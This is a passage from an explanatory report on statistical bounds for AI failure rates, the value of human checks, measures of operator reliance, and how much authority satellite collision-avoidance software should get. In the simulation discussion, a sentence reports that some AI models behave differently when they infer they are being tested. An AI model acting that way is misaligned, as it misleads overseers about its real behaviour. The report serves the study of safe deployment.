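Suppose the program has made 300 recommendations and none was wrong. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives

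f ≈ 3/n,

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, and they also apply it to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Subgroups matter for machines too. If only 30 of the 300 clean recommendations came during solar storms, the upper bound on the error rate during storms is about 10%.

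Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight sets of test questions that developers use to check AI models for harmful output. Seven of the eight were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which takes 299 trials without a failure, but none was large enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which takes 2,995. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 59% chance of completing 520 trials without a failure.

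*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, explains that the "95%" means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the bound. To claim that, engineers also need a starting belief about the rate, based on the design or on earlier tests. The study describes a cautious way to include one. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as being 80% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and then calculate with the least favourable belief that fits the statement.

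Each failure during testing increases the number of trials needed to show that a system is reliable. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate is below 5%, with 90% confidence, takes 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 132 if there are three. Testers should set these numbers before they start. If a developer restarts the count after every failure without repairing anything, even a program that fails 1% of the time will eventually complete 300 trials in a row without a failure.

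Developers can often fix or plan for a failure they have seen, so they may worry more about kinds of failure they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next trial produces a new kind of failure. The method builds on the Good–Turing estimator of 1953, which in its simplest form is the share of trials that produced a kind of failure seen only once. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 500 trials, the estimated chance that the next trial produces a new kind is about 1.2%.

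Developers can check the bound that Li and colleagues calculate as often as they like without making it invalid, so they can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of AI agents writing software, the bound was tighter than those calculated directly from the older estimator. Someone still has to judge whether two failures are of the same kind, which is harder for bad medical recommendations than for deleted databases.

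### What makes these bounds wrong

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and take place in the conditions where the machine will work. Kaur points out that if the conditions differ, a record without failures puts no limit on the failure rate unless someone can justify a link between the test and the real task. For example, 30,000 recommendations without a failure during low solar activity are very weak evidence of how the machine will perform in a severe solar storm.

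A software update creates a similar problem, because the clean record comes from the old version. Testers can rerun the old cases to check whether the update broke anything that used to work. But if the developers could see those cases while writing the update, a good score may not carry over to new cases.

Trials also tend to come in batches. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a batch and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose the 300 clean recommendations came from 12 shifts, with 25 in each, and that ρ is 0.1 because all the recommendations in a shift relied on the same tracking data. They are then worth about 88 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. (The correction is only approximate.)

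What counts as a trial also matters. When Anthropic tested its model Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the published results don't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. Kaur notes that this number matters most to users, because they receive responses.

A machine and its checker can make the same errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models an AI checker that errs in 2% of ordinary cases but, in the worst version, always errs when a common cause has also misled the systems it checks. If these shared failures make up a tenth of all cases, the checker's overall error rate is about 12%, and most of its errors occur when the other systems are also wrong and a check is needed. Testing the checker only on ordinary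 cases would not reveal this.

### When a check is worth its cost

A measured reliability can tell the controller which recommendations to check. Suppose the advice is right with probability p, an undetected error costs L, a check costs C, and a check finds an error with probability d. On average, checking prevents a loss of d(1 − p)L, so she should check when

d(1 − p)L > C.

Suppose an undetected error costs €1,000,000, and a check costs €2,000 and finds 80% of errors. If the system's advice is right 99% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of €8,000, so the operator should make it. If accuracy rises to 99.9%, the average loss prevented falls to €800, which is less than the check costs, so the operator should skip it.

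Checking the advice and skipping the checks are equally good choices when the advice is wrong once in 400 times. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 1,200 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the program is wrong less often than that. Three hundred recommendations without an error are therefore not enough to justify skipping the checks.

An operator who knows only a system's average reliability can also miss the cases that need checking. Suppose the program is right 99.9% of the time under a quiet sun and 99% of the time in storms, and that a tenth of its recommendations come in storms. Its overall reliability is then 99.81%, and a check prevents an average loss of €1,520, which is less than the check costs. A controller who knew only the overall figure would never check, even in storms, when each check would prevent an average loss of four times its cost.

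The value of a check depends heavily on d, the share of errors the controller finds. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading and still took in nothing that contradicted the machine. If a controller works like that and finds only a tenth of the errors, her check costs €2,000 but prevents only €1,000 in losses, even when the advice is wrong 1% of the time.

The simple rule leaves out the harm done when the controller checks good advice and wrongly rejects it. If she does this with probability s, at a cost of K each time, checking is worthwhile only if d(1 − p)L > C + spK. Suppose K is €100,000 and p is 99%. If she wrongly rejects 2% of good advice, the right-hand side is about €4,000 and checking is still worthwhile. If she rejects 10%, it is €11,900, and she would do better to accept all the advice.

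She can also choose how deeply to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that quick checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones require an independent calculation or an expert's opinion. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for choosing between levels, which is to compare only the added cost of the deeper check with the added loss it prevents. If a second analyst costs another €8,000 and raises d from 0.8 to 0.95, he prevents a further loss of €1,500 on average when the advice is right 99% of the time, so he isn't worth calling. He would be worth calling if the advice were right only 90% of the time.

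*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows such a rule when it knows the error rate. The reviewer checked financial briefs drafted by another AI. It was told to count a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the rate was 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases. At 5%, where a full check and no check had nearly the same expected loss of time, it checked every line in 54% of cases. It adjusted in the right direction but made too little use of partial checks. The experiment is not evidence about people, who rarely know the error rate.

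Buyers can ask for systems that are easier to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, recommends asking vendors whether the system can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations. In a pilot project, buyers can run the same input three times to see if the answer changes, and look up whether the cited passages exist. Both tests cost almost nothing. If checking an answer takes nearly as long as working it out, the tool doesn't pay for itself when people check every answer.

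An organisation should keep checking a random sample even where the rule favours skipping checks. Otherwise it will not notice when the machine gets worse, and its value for p will become out of date.

### Errors too severe to average

Deciding by average cost suits an organisation that can absorb its losses. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 99.9% of the time. Checking them all would cost €2,000,000 and prevent an average loss of €800,000, so checking none is cheaper on average. But there is a 63% chance that at least one recommendation is wrong. A company with hundreds of satellites can absorb the resulting loss, but a university with one satellite may not be able to.

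When an error could kill people, it makes more sense to decide first how often it may happen. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats this as a value judgement that a public authority has to make before testing begins. It compares the choice to aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by flying, because the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers have to argue from the design, for instance by showing that a catastrophe would require several independent parts to fail at once.

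Once the organisation has set a limit, it can compare that limit with the rate of errors that get past both the program and the check, (1 − p)(1 − d). If the program is right 99.9% of the time (p) and the check finds 80% of its errors (d), this rate is two in 10,000. To meet a limit of one in 100,000, the controller must check everything and find at least 99% of the errors. If she can't, the organisation needs another safeguard that doesn't tend to miss the same errors, or it should not use the program for that decision.

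### Measuring what operators do

So far d and s have been assumptions, and someone has to measure them in real operators. The *overreliance rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that an operator accepts. The *underreliance rate* is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Testers need both, as an example with 90 right recommendations and ten wrong ones shows. (It assumes that an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation finds the right answer herself.)

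| Operator | Overreliance | Underreliance | Agreement with the machine | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | 90 |
| Checks, catching six errors and rejecting nine good recommendations | 4 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 85% | 87 |
| Rejects 15 recommendations at random (on average) | 8.5 of 10 | 13.5 of 90 | 85% | 78 |

The operator who checks and the one who guesses agree with the machine equally often, so their agreement rates can't be used to distinguish them. The number of correct outcomes can also mislead. The operator who accepts everything gets three more right than the one who checks, but she also accepts every wrong recommendation. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs €1,000,000 and rejecting a right one costs €20,000, her mistakes cost €10,000,000, compared with €4,180,000 for the operator who checks. Checking is less expensive than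 accepting everything whenever a wrong acceptance costs more than one and a half times as much as a wrong rejection. It is more expensive if the wrong rejection is the dangerous mistake, as when a controller refuses a manoeuvre that her satellite needs.

The 3/n rule also applies to people, although the exact formula is better when there are few trials. An operator who catches all ten planted errors in a test could still miss as many as 26% of errors in the long run. Ten planted errors are therefore enough to identify a very poor checker but too few to show that a checker is good.

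Researchers have only recently begun to measure reliance this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants.

The two rates don't measure whether advice changed an operator's answer, since she may have reached the same answer by herself. About half of the experiments therefore record her answer before she sees the advice, and count only the cases where either her answer or the advice is right and the other is wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switches to the machine's right answer after giving a wrong one. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her right answer when the machine is wrong. By these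 measures, the dermatology doctors whom Chanda and colleagues tested were about as likely to keep a wrong answer despite right advice as to give up a right answer for wrong advice. Asking people to answer first is itself a way to reduce overreliance, so an operator who sees the advice at once may do worse than she did in the test.

### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking operators how far they trust a machine is much easier than measuring whether that trust matches the machine's ability. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to match people's trust to a system's ability, and found that the way researchers measured the match often made the results hard to interpret.

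Researchers most often compared people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one, and counted trust as calibrated if it was higher for the first. That only shows that people can tell the two apart. Someone who rates a 60% reliable system at 80%, and a 90% reliable one at 95%, would pass while overtrusting both. Other researchers calculated how closely trust rose and fell with reliability, but trust can do so and still change more than reliability does. Eighteen papers compared what people did with what they should have done. This comes closest to what an employer needs to know, although people also rely on a machine to save effort, not only because they trust it.

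People generally trusted reliable systems more, but a change in reliability could skew their judgment. In one experiment, people judged a system whose reliability fell from perfect to 80% to be less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. Telling people about the system's current reliability often helped, while explanations helped only sometimes. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, people did better with a cue that appeared only when they were relying on the system too much or too little than with a constant display of its performance.

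None of the studies took place in the field, few recruited experts, and only two of the papers were about medicine. The review's searches ended in November 2022, but Raees and Papangelis found that newer studies also recruited few experts.

People's opinion of a system can also change when its performance does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to review a system that located objects in photographs. Participants thought the system became less accurate, although its accuracy never changed. Those who corrected its outlines by hand rated it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. When the task was to pick out the words that best identified a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, participants thought the system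 improved, and correcting it did not lower their trust. A plant that asks operators to correct its diagnostic aid may therefore make them trust it less than its accuracy warrants.

A trust score can be misleading. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tries to adjust users' trust as they work by comparing a score for their trust with a score for the system's trustworthiness. At the start of every session, before the user and the system had interacted, the comparison showed too little trust. This gap was an artefact of basing the two scores on different kinds of evidence. Questionnaires can still help explain why operators reject good advice, but they can't replace a count of the advice they accept and reject.

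### When there is no right answer to calibrate to

All these measures need someone to establish which recommendations were right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have applied trust calibration far beyond the decisions where that is possible. They accept it for "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, but not for "large-world" problems, in which people may not know all their options or may still be working out what they want.

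In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool was well placed, but that trust did not help him consider waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience.

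Trust that is specific to a function, in Lee and See's sense, would solve part of this problem. The tool was reliable for measuring distance, but the hiker relied on it to judge safety, which nobody had tested it for. Specific trust still would not have prompted him to consider turning back. Benk and Sokol want tools that help people set out their goals and options before choosing. They offer no experiment showing that this leads to better decisions, and they admit that decisions are hard to judge except by their results.

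Their criticism applies to only some of the decisions in this field. Some questions have a right answer, such as whether a pump is failing or where a piece of debris was at noon. But how much fuel to spend on avoiding a small risk depends on what the satellite's operator values. A record of correct predictions is a reason to trust the program's predictions, but it isn't a reason to let the program make that trade-off.

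### Widening the machine's authority in stages

A system that has done well in tests will still encounter unexpected situations in use. An organisation can limit the damage by giving it authority in stages, and by deciding before each stage what evidence would justify the next.

| Stage | What the machine may do | What the organisation can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Advise on invented or recorded cases | Failures by function and condition, including rare conditions |
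| Shadow operation | Produce advice from live data, which nobody acts on | Failures on real data, and disagreements with operators |
| Approval of each action | Recommend actions, which happen only if a person approves | Operators' overreliance and underreliance |
| Bounded autonomy | Act by itself within set limits while a person monitors | Failures without a prior check, and whether people step in in time |

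*Simulation* lets testers create a hundred solar storms in an afternoon, but only of the kinds they can imagine. Some AI models, Kaur notes, also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, which is another reason not to rely on simulation alone.

In *shadow operation*, the machine runs on live data without acting, and analysts compare its outputs with what the operators decided and what happened. The operators shouldn't see those outputs, because they might start to follow them, and agreement would then prove little. A disagreement doesn't prove that the machine was wrong, either. If a controller moved her satellite to avoid a close pass and the program would have left it alone, nobody can observe what would have happened without the move, although analysts may be able to reconstruct the pass from later tracking data.

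Shadow operation can be slow. By ESA's figures, a typical satellite in low orbit has about two conjunctions a week that need detailed analysis, so 300 cases would take nearly three years. A fleet of 20 satellites would produce them in under two months, but those months might not include a solar storm, and one faulty forecast could affect all 20 satellites at once. (The next section covers ESA's own shadow trials.)

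Under *approval of each action*, operators see the machine's advice for the first time. The machine's error rate may be the same as before, but the organisation now has to find out how many of those errors operators accept. To test this, the organisation can plant wrong recommendations, provided that they can't affect the real equipment.

Under *bounded autonomy*, the person moves from in the loop to on the loop for part of the work. The checking rule and the limit on severe errors help determine which part. The program might move the satellite on its own when the sun is quiet, the tracking data are less than a day old and the manoeuvre needs little fuel. Otherwise, it should hand the decision back early enough for the controller to make it properly.

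Adding a new function to a system needs particular care, because people carry over their expectations from the old ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults use one simulated AI assistant for three tasks in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

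Biswas and colleagues regard a complete reset as the rational response. That seems too strict, since an assistant that is good at one task may well be better than average at another. It is more worrying that, within a task, participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial. Their beliefs about the assistant then strongly predicted whether they let it answer for them.

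Distrust can also spread. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which one inaccurate system made people check similar but independent systems more often. By contrast, the Berlin students who saw an alarm fail kept trusting the same aid's diagnoses. Nobody has established when trust spreads, so an organisation should measure reliance on each new function instead of assuming that trust will or won't carry over.

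After any significant change, the machine should go back to an earlier stage. For a small repair, it may be enough to rerun the recorded cases and return to shadow operation for a few weeks. A retrained model should start again in simulation. The same applies if failures exceed the agreed number or the work moves into untested conditions. The organisation should tell its operators about the change, since their trust is based on the previous version.

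## Who should decide when two satellites may collide?

Satellite operators have given machines very different amounts of authority. At NASA, analysts study a close approach that looks dangerous before anyone moves a satellite. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to the end of May 2026, about one every 76 seconds, according to the company's report to the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses them (SpaceX, 2026). Both organisations judge danger mainly by the collision probability (Pc), which can be low because a satellite is safe or because the other object's position is uncertain.

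### From warning to manoeuvre

The controller in the night-shift scene has an hour to decide about a dead rocket stage, but a case like hers usually begins days earlier. The US Space Force tracks objects with radars and telescopes, and catalogues those in low orbit that are larger than about 10 cm. NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* (2026) explains that most of these sensors have other jobs and that military needs come first, so an operator who wants a more accurate position for a piece of debris can't simply order new measurements.

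The Space Force screens satellites against the catalogue up to three times a day. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's predicted path and picks out every object that enters it. The satellite's operator receives a conjunction data message for each of these objects, which describes the predicted encounter and the uncertainty in both objects' positions.

In low orbit, the first warning message comes at most about seven days before the closest approach, because drag from the upper atmosphere makes longer predictions unreliable. *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence* (Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith, 2025) reports that most high-risk cases produce fewer than seven messages. After a solar storm, the first may arrive less than eight hours before the closest approach. Messages can also be out of date. In NASA's example,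 an operator submits a prediction at noon that starts from midnight data. Screening takes eight hours and analysis takes two, so the data are 22 hours old when the analysis is finished.

The Space Force leaves the next step, assessing the risk, to the satellite's operator. For NASA's uncrewed missions, a team called CARA assesses the risk. Its analysts calculate the probability of collision (Pc) and check whether the data are good enough to act on. If the last observations of a piece of debris are too old to support a prediction, moving the satellite could make the situation worse.

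When the risk is high enough, the operator plans a manoeuvre. Acting early saves fuel, because a small push then moves the satellite as far from danger as a larger push later. But most warnings fade as new tracking data comes in, so an operator who waits often doesn't need to manoeuvre at all. NASA offers no firm rule for this choice, and notes that it often depends on practical matters such as who will be on shift. The operator must decide by the "maneuver commitment point", after which there is no time left to carry out the manoeuvre.

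NASA recommends a manoeuvre that cuts the probability of collision to about 1 in 300,000 or lower and doesn't raise the risk from any other object above 1 in 10,000. The controller therefore sends the planned path back for screening before committing to it.

If a satellite may hit a dead rocket stage, the satellite's operator can decide alone what to do, because the rocket stage can't steer. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator has probably seen the same warning and may also be planning a manoeuvre. Two manoeuvres that are each sensible on their own can together put the satellites on a collision course. NASA therefore tells operators to contact each other, agree which satellite will move, and keep the other on its published path until the danger has passed.

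### What a low probability can mean

To calculate Pc, analysts usually simplify the encounter. The two objects pass so quickly that analysts need only consider where the second object crosses a plane drawn through the satellite at right angles to the objects' relative motion. The predicted crossing point is a distance d from the satellite. The real crossing point may lie anywhere around the predicted one, with a bell-shaped spread of σ in each direction. The objects collide if the real crossing point is within R of the satellite, where R is the sum of their radii.

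When R is much smaller than σ, the chance of a collision is close to the area of that small circle, πR², multiplied by the height of the bell curve at distance d, which is exp(−d²/2σ²)/(2πσ²). This gives

Pc ≈ (R²/2σ²)·exp(−d²/2σ²).

Suppose R is 10 m and the controller's satellite is predicted to miss the rocket stage by 500 m. In reality the predicted distance would change with each new observation, but here it stays the same so that only the uncertainty changes.

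| Time before closest approach | Uncertainty (σ) | Pc | d/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six days | 5 km | 2×10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) | 0.1 |
| Two days | 354 m | 1.5×10⁻⁴ (1 in 6,800) | 1.4 |
| Half a day | 100 m | 2×10⁻⁸ (1 in 54 million) | 5 |

The first and last figures are both well below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, but for opposite reasons. Half a day ahead, the controller knows that the rocket stage will almost certainly miss. Six days ahead, the stage could be anywhere in a region many kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is small.

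If the 5 km uncertainty is accurate, the early figure is correct, and about two in every million such encounters will end in a collision. But the figure mostly reflects that uncertainty, and one good radar observation could change it completely. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, warn that Pc can create a false sense of safety when the uncertainty is large, an effect analysts call dilution.

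A controller can tell whether a low collision probability (Pc) may be due to poor tracking by comparing the predicted miss distance, d, with the uncertainty in the satellites' relative position, σ. For a given d, Pc is highest when σ is d/√2, or when d/σ is about 1.4. Above that ratio, better tracking that leaves the predicted miss unchanged will lower Pc. Below it, better tracking will at first raise Pc, so the controller shouldn't treat a low Pc as good news. Satcat's *Pc dilution*, the documentation for a commercial conjunction service, also describes predicted positions that are close together compared with their uncertainty as a warning sign.

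Satcat also reports the highest collision probability (Pc) that any rescaling of the uncertainty could produce. In the simplified model this maximum is R²/(e·d²), where d is the predicted miss distance and e is about 2.718. When R is 10 m, the maximum exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if d is less than about 607 m. The rocket stage passes at 500 m, so its maximum is 1 in 6,800. Satcat classes such a case as serious enough to justify a manoeuvre, though perhaps a larger one than usual.

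NASA's warning against acting on poor data seems the better guide six days ahead. To cut Pc by NASA's recommended factor of about 30, the controller would then have to widen the miss distance to about 13 km, compared with about 1.1 km once σ has fallen to 354 m. She should ask for more tracking while there is still time to get it. If the data are still poor at the commitment point, she faces a harder choice between making a large manoeuvre that is probably unnecessary and accepting a risk that nobody can measure well.

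An understated uncertainty is harder to notice than an overstated one. Suppose the other object is a working satellite whose operator reports a σ of 100 m when the real value is 354 m. The controller calculates a risk of 1 in 54 million instead of 1 in 6,800. The ratio d/σ looks reassuring, so it doesn't expose the error. SpaceX says other operators have sent it predictions with overly optimistic uncertainties, and some with physically implausible paths. To find such errors, someone has to compare the operator's earlier predictions with where the satellite actually went. A proposal in Aerospace America would have operators publish limits on where their satellites could be, and coordinate when independent estimates differ too much.

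### Thresholds at NASA, ESA and SpaceX

NASA recommends acting to avoid a collision when its probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, although a cautious mission can choose a stricter threshold. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that ESA also uses 1 in 10,000. When a case exceeds that threshold, several ESA teams typically start preparing a manoeuvre, but people can still decide to leave the satellite where it is.

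SpaceX's satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times lower, and SpaceX also applies criteria based on the predicted miss distance. In the six months, its first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres, or about 36 a year per satellite, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015, or about 46 a year per satellite. The total for the previous six months was 148,696, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

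The lower threshold makes sense for a large fleet because small risks add up. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, they would have prevented an average of about one collision every eight years, or 0.06 in six months. The real benefit was probably larger, since some of the risks must have been well above the threshold.

Small risks add up for a single satellite too. A satellite that passes a thousand objects, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision, has a total risk of about 1%. An operator who moves the satellite only when the risk from a single pass exceeds 1 in 10,000 avoids none of it. Dan Oltrogge, quoted in Kratos' *The growing gap between orbital data collection and data confidence*, cites a study in which typical operators removed less than 10% of their collision risk because they relied on free public data and lax thresholds. Kratos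 sells systems for running satellites, so it has an interest in this conclusion. NASA holds that a threshold of 1 in 10,000 has historically balanced safety against disruption. Both may be right, since a satellite that avoids only the worst cases can still have a low total risk if it passes few objects.

SpaceX's threshold also gives some protection against dilution. In the example, the risk at six days is 1 in 500,000, which is far below NASA's threshold but above SpaceX's. With the same objects and predicted miss, Pc would stay above SpaceX's threshold of 3 in 10 million until the uncertainty reached about 13 km.

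But every manoeuvre uses propellant and makes other operators' predictions out of date. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months, and usually moved its own satellites. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two companies often agree that the other operator is responsible for moving early on and SpaceX is responsible closer to the encounter. Each can then act without calling the other every time, and SpaceX can still move if the other operator fails to. Outside such arrangements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times.

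SpaceX reported these figures itself, and it wants the regulator to demand similar reports from its competitors. Until its competitors publish such reports, nobody can say how SpaceX's record compares with theirs.

### CREAM and the attempt to forecast risk

ESA started developing its CREAM software (Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation) in 2020 to reduce operators' workload, false alerts and response times. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes its two main parts. AutoCA, which works for a single operator, groups incoming messages into events, estimates the risk and recommends a manoeuvre. AutoSTM is a shared platform for cases that involve two working satellites. It uses agreed rules to identify who should move, passes proposals between the operators, and can start a negotiation or bring in a mediator.

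AutoCA also uses machine learning to forecast the contents of later messages. These forecasts would be valuable at the commitment point. Two days before the encounter in the example, the controller sees a risk of 1 in 6,800. If she knew that better tracking would lower it to 1 in 54 million, she could decide not to move the satellite.

In 2019, ESA held a public contest to predict the final risk of each conjunction from earlier messages. The entrants' models barely beat simple baselines, such as assuming that the latest estimate would not change.

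NASA's newer results are only slightly more encouraging. Mashiku and colleagues tried several kinds of machine learning on about 450,000 conjunctions from 2015 to 2018. One network sorted cases by risk with 94.4% accuracy and caught all the high-risk ones. But they counted any collision probability above 1 in 100 million as high risk, partly because dangerous cases were so rare. They judged the improvement over ordinary collision probability thresholds "extremely marginal".

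Another network processed the messages in sequence and predicted how far apart the objects would pass. The test data contained only 782 events, 27 of them high-risk. On average, the network made its prediction 1.8 days ahead and was off by 211 m, but its worst error was 2,480 m. With σ at 100 m, an error of 211 m that reduces the predicted miss distance from 500 m to 289 m raises Pc from 1 in 54 million to about 1 in 13,000.

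Mashiku and colleagues concluded that these methods were not ready for operational decisions. The networks they tested were small by current standards, and a larger one might do better. But it would still have some difficulty, because the next message depends on what the radars observe, how the sun behaves and whether the other satellite manoeuvres, and past messages contain little information about any of these. The researchers see more promise in using machine learning to choose which cases an analyst should examine, which is sensible, though it would expose analysts to omission errors.

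CREAM's developers plan to test both parts in shadow operations before opening the system to operators generally. ESA is also preparing demonstrations in orbit, some with the software aboard other missions. Gugeanu's summary, written for a conference in July 2026, describes these plans but gives no results.

The shadow operations can show whether CREAM's forecasts match later messages and whether its manoeuvres would have removed the danger. They can't show directly that it prevents collisions. Among 1,000 conjunctions, each with a Pc of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of collisions is 0.1, so there would probably be none even if the system did nothing. Coordination is even harder to test this way, because no proposals are sent for other operators to answer. ESA would need operators on both sides to take part in the test.

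### How much authority to give the machine

The usual argument for more autonomy is that fleets are becoming too large for the people who run them. In the opinion article *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Martin Halliwell (2026), a former chief technology officer of the satellite company SES, argues that AI should manage a fleet while people supervise, set the rules and step in when necessary. Poole had earlier argued, in a publication of the US Air Force's Air University, that human-in-the-loop control would not work for the largest fleets without far more staff, equipment and money.

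Eutelsat has already made the change, going from more than 50 operators to five, according to SatNews (2026). When the company told government clients, they didn't believe that so few people could manage the fleet, although Eutelsat had been doing it for three years. Three years of normal service is some evidence that five people are enough on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence that they would be enough during a severe solar storm.

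SpaceX could easily afford to have a person approve every Starlink manoeuvre, but this would add very little. If each approval took ten minutes, the company would need about eight people on duty at any time. They would see the same data as the software, and a needless manoeuvre does far less harm than a collision, so they would rarely have a good reason to refuse. They would probably stop checking the data after a few thousand approvals.

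Oktenli accepts that people shouldn't approve every small correction, but he objects to letting a probability trigger a manoeuvre by itself. When software moves a satellite after comparing Pc with a threshold, it relies on the judgement of whoever chose that threshold months or years earlier. At SpaceX, someone chose a threshold of 3 in 10 million, and the satellites then applied that decision thousands of times a week.

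He therefore wants operators to keep three layers separate. An evidence layer estimates where the objects are and how uncertain those positions are. A decision layer compares the possible responses, including their drawbacks. An authority layer sets out which manoeuvres the machine may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can stop it. Two cases with the same Pc could then be treated differently if, for example, one involved old data or a crewed spacecraft.

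Oktenli's main rule is that the machine's authority should shrink as the evidence gets worse. If the data are old, the models disagree or nobody can reach the other operator, the software may keep monitoring, request new observations and prepare options. It may also carry out the safest response that people have already approved for such conditions. It shouldn't gain authority just because time is running out.

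This rule works well for a single case, but across a fleet it can send people many cases at once, because solar storms make predictions worse for many satellites at the same time. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 satellites produces 2,000 cases a week that need detailed analysis, in line with ESA's figures for a typical satellite. If the software handles 95% of them, people get about 14 a day. If a storm leaves half the cases too uncertain for the software, people get about six an hour, with the worst data and the least time. Mashiku and colleagues describe a high-risk conjunction that appeared only hours ahead, after solar activity had changed the predictions.

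The operator could keep enough controllers on call for a storm, or decide in advance what each satellite should do if nobody answers. Doing nothing may be the wrong response, so Oktenli's exception for responses approved in advance is essential to his scheme. He has not tested the scheme in an experiment.

For automated manoeuvres, NASA wants the satellite to report its plan early enough for screening, and then to follow the plan unless safety requires a change. It also wants people on the ground to be able to pause or abort any manoeuvre. The Space Force screens every eight hours, so a plan that just misses one round may wait up to 16 hours for a result. That delay is inconvenient, but it gives a controller on the loop enough time to investigate and use her veto. She doesn't have enough time to do this if the possible collision is detected less than eight hours ahead.

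Even with enough time, an operator needs a display that lets her follow many satellites at once. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes a prototype interface for one operator supervising several autonomous satellites, but leaves detailed analysis of how well it works to future work.

We can combine these proposals by having people decide the cases where they have information or responsibilities that the machine lacks. The table shows one possible division.

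| Case | Who decides | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Small manoeuvre to avoid well-tracked debris | The machine, within limits that people have set | The satellite moves |
| Debris with old or conflicting data | The controller, after requesting more tracking | The satellite follows a response approved for poor data |
| Another working satellite | The two operators, through a standing agreement or a call | The satellite that the agreement names moves |
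| Large manoeuvre, long interruption of service or crewed spacecraft nearby | The controller, with a second person's approval | The satellite follows a response approved for that mission |

The last column is the most important because it determines what happens in the worst case. For the third row, operators need an agreement before the emergency, but SpaceX says that some operators, especially Chinese and Russian ones, often share neither their predictions nor their contact details. In such cases SpaceX moves its own satellite, which works as long as only one of the two operators follows this policy or both announce their plans.

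### What is known about the controllers

Researchers know little about the people who would make these decisions. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, found few studies of satellite controllers and drew most of their evidence from aviation, medicine and industry. They attribute the shortage partly to secrecy, since many satellites belong to armed forces or use confidential designs.

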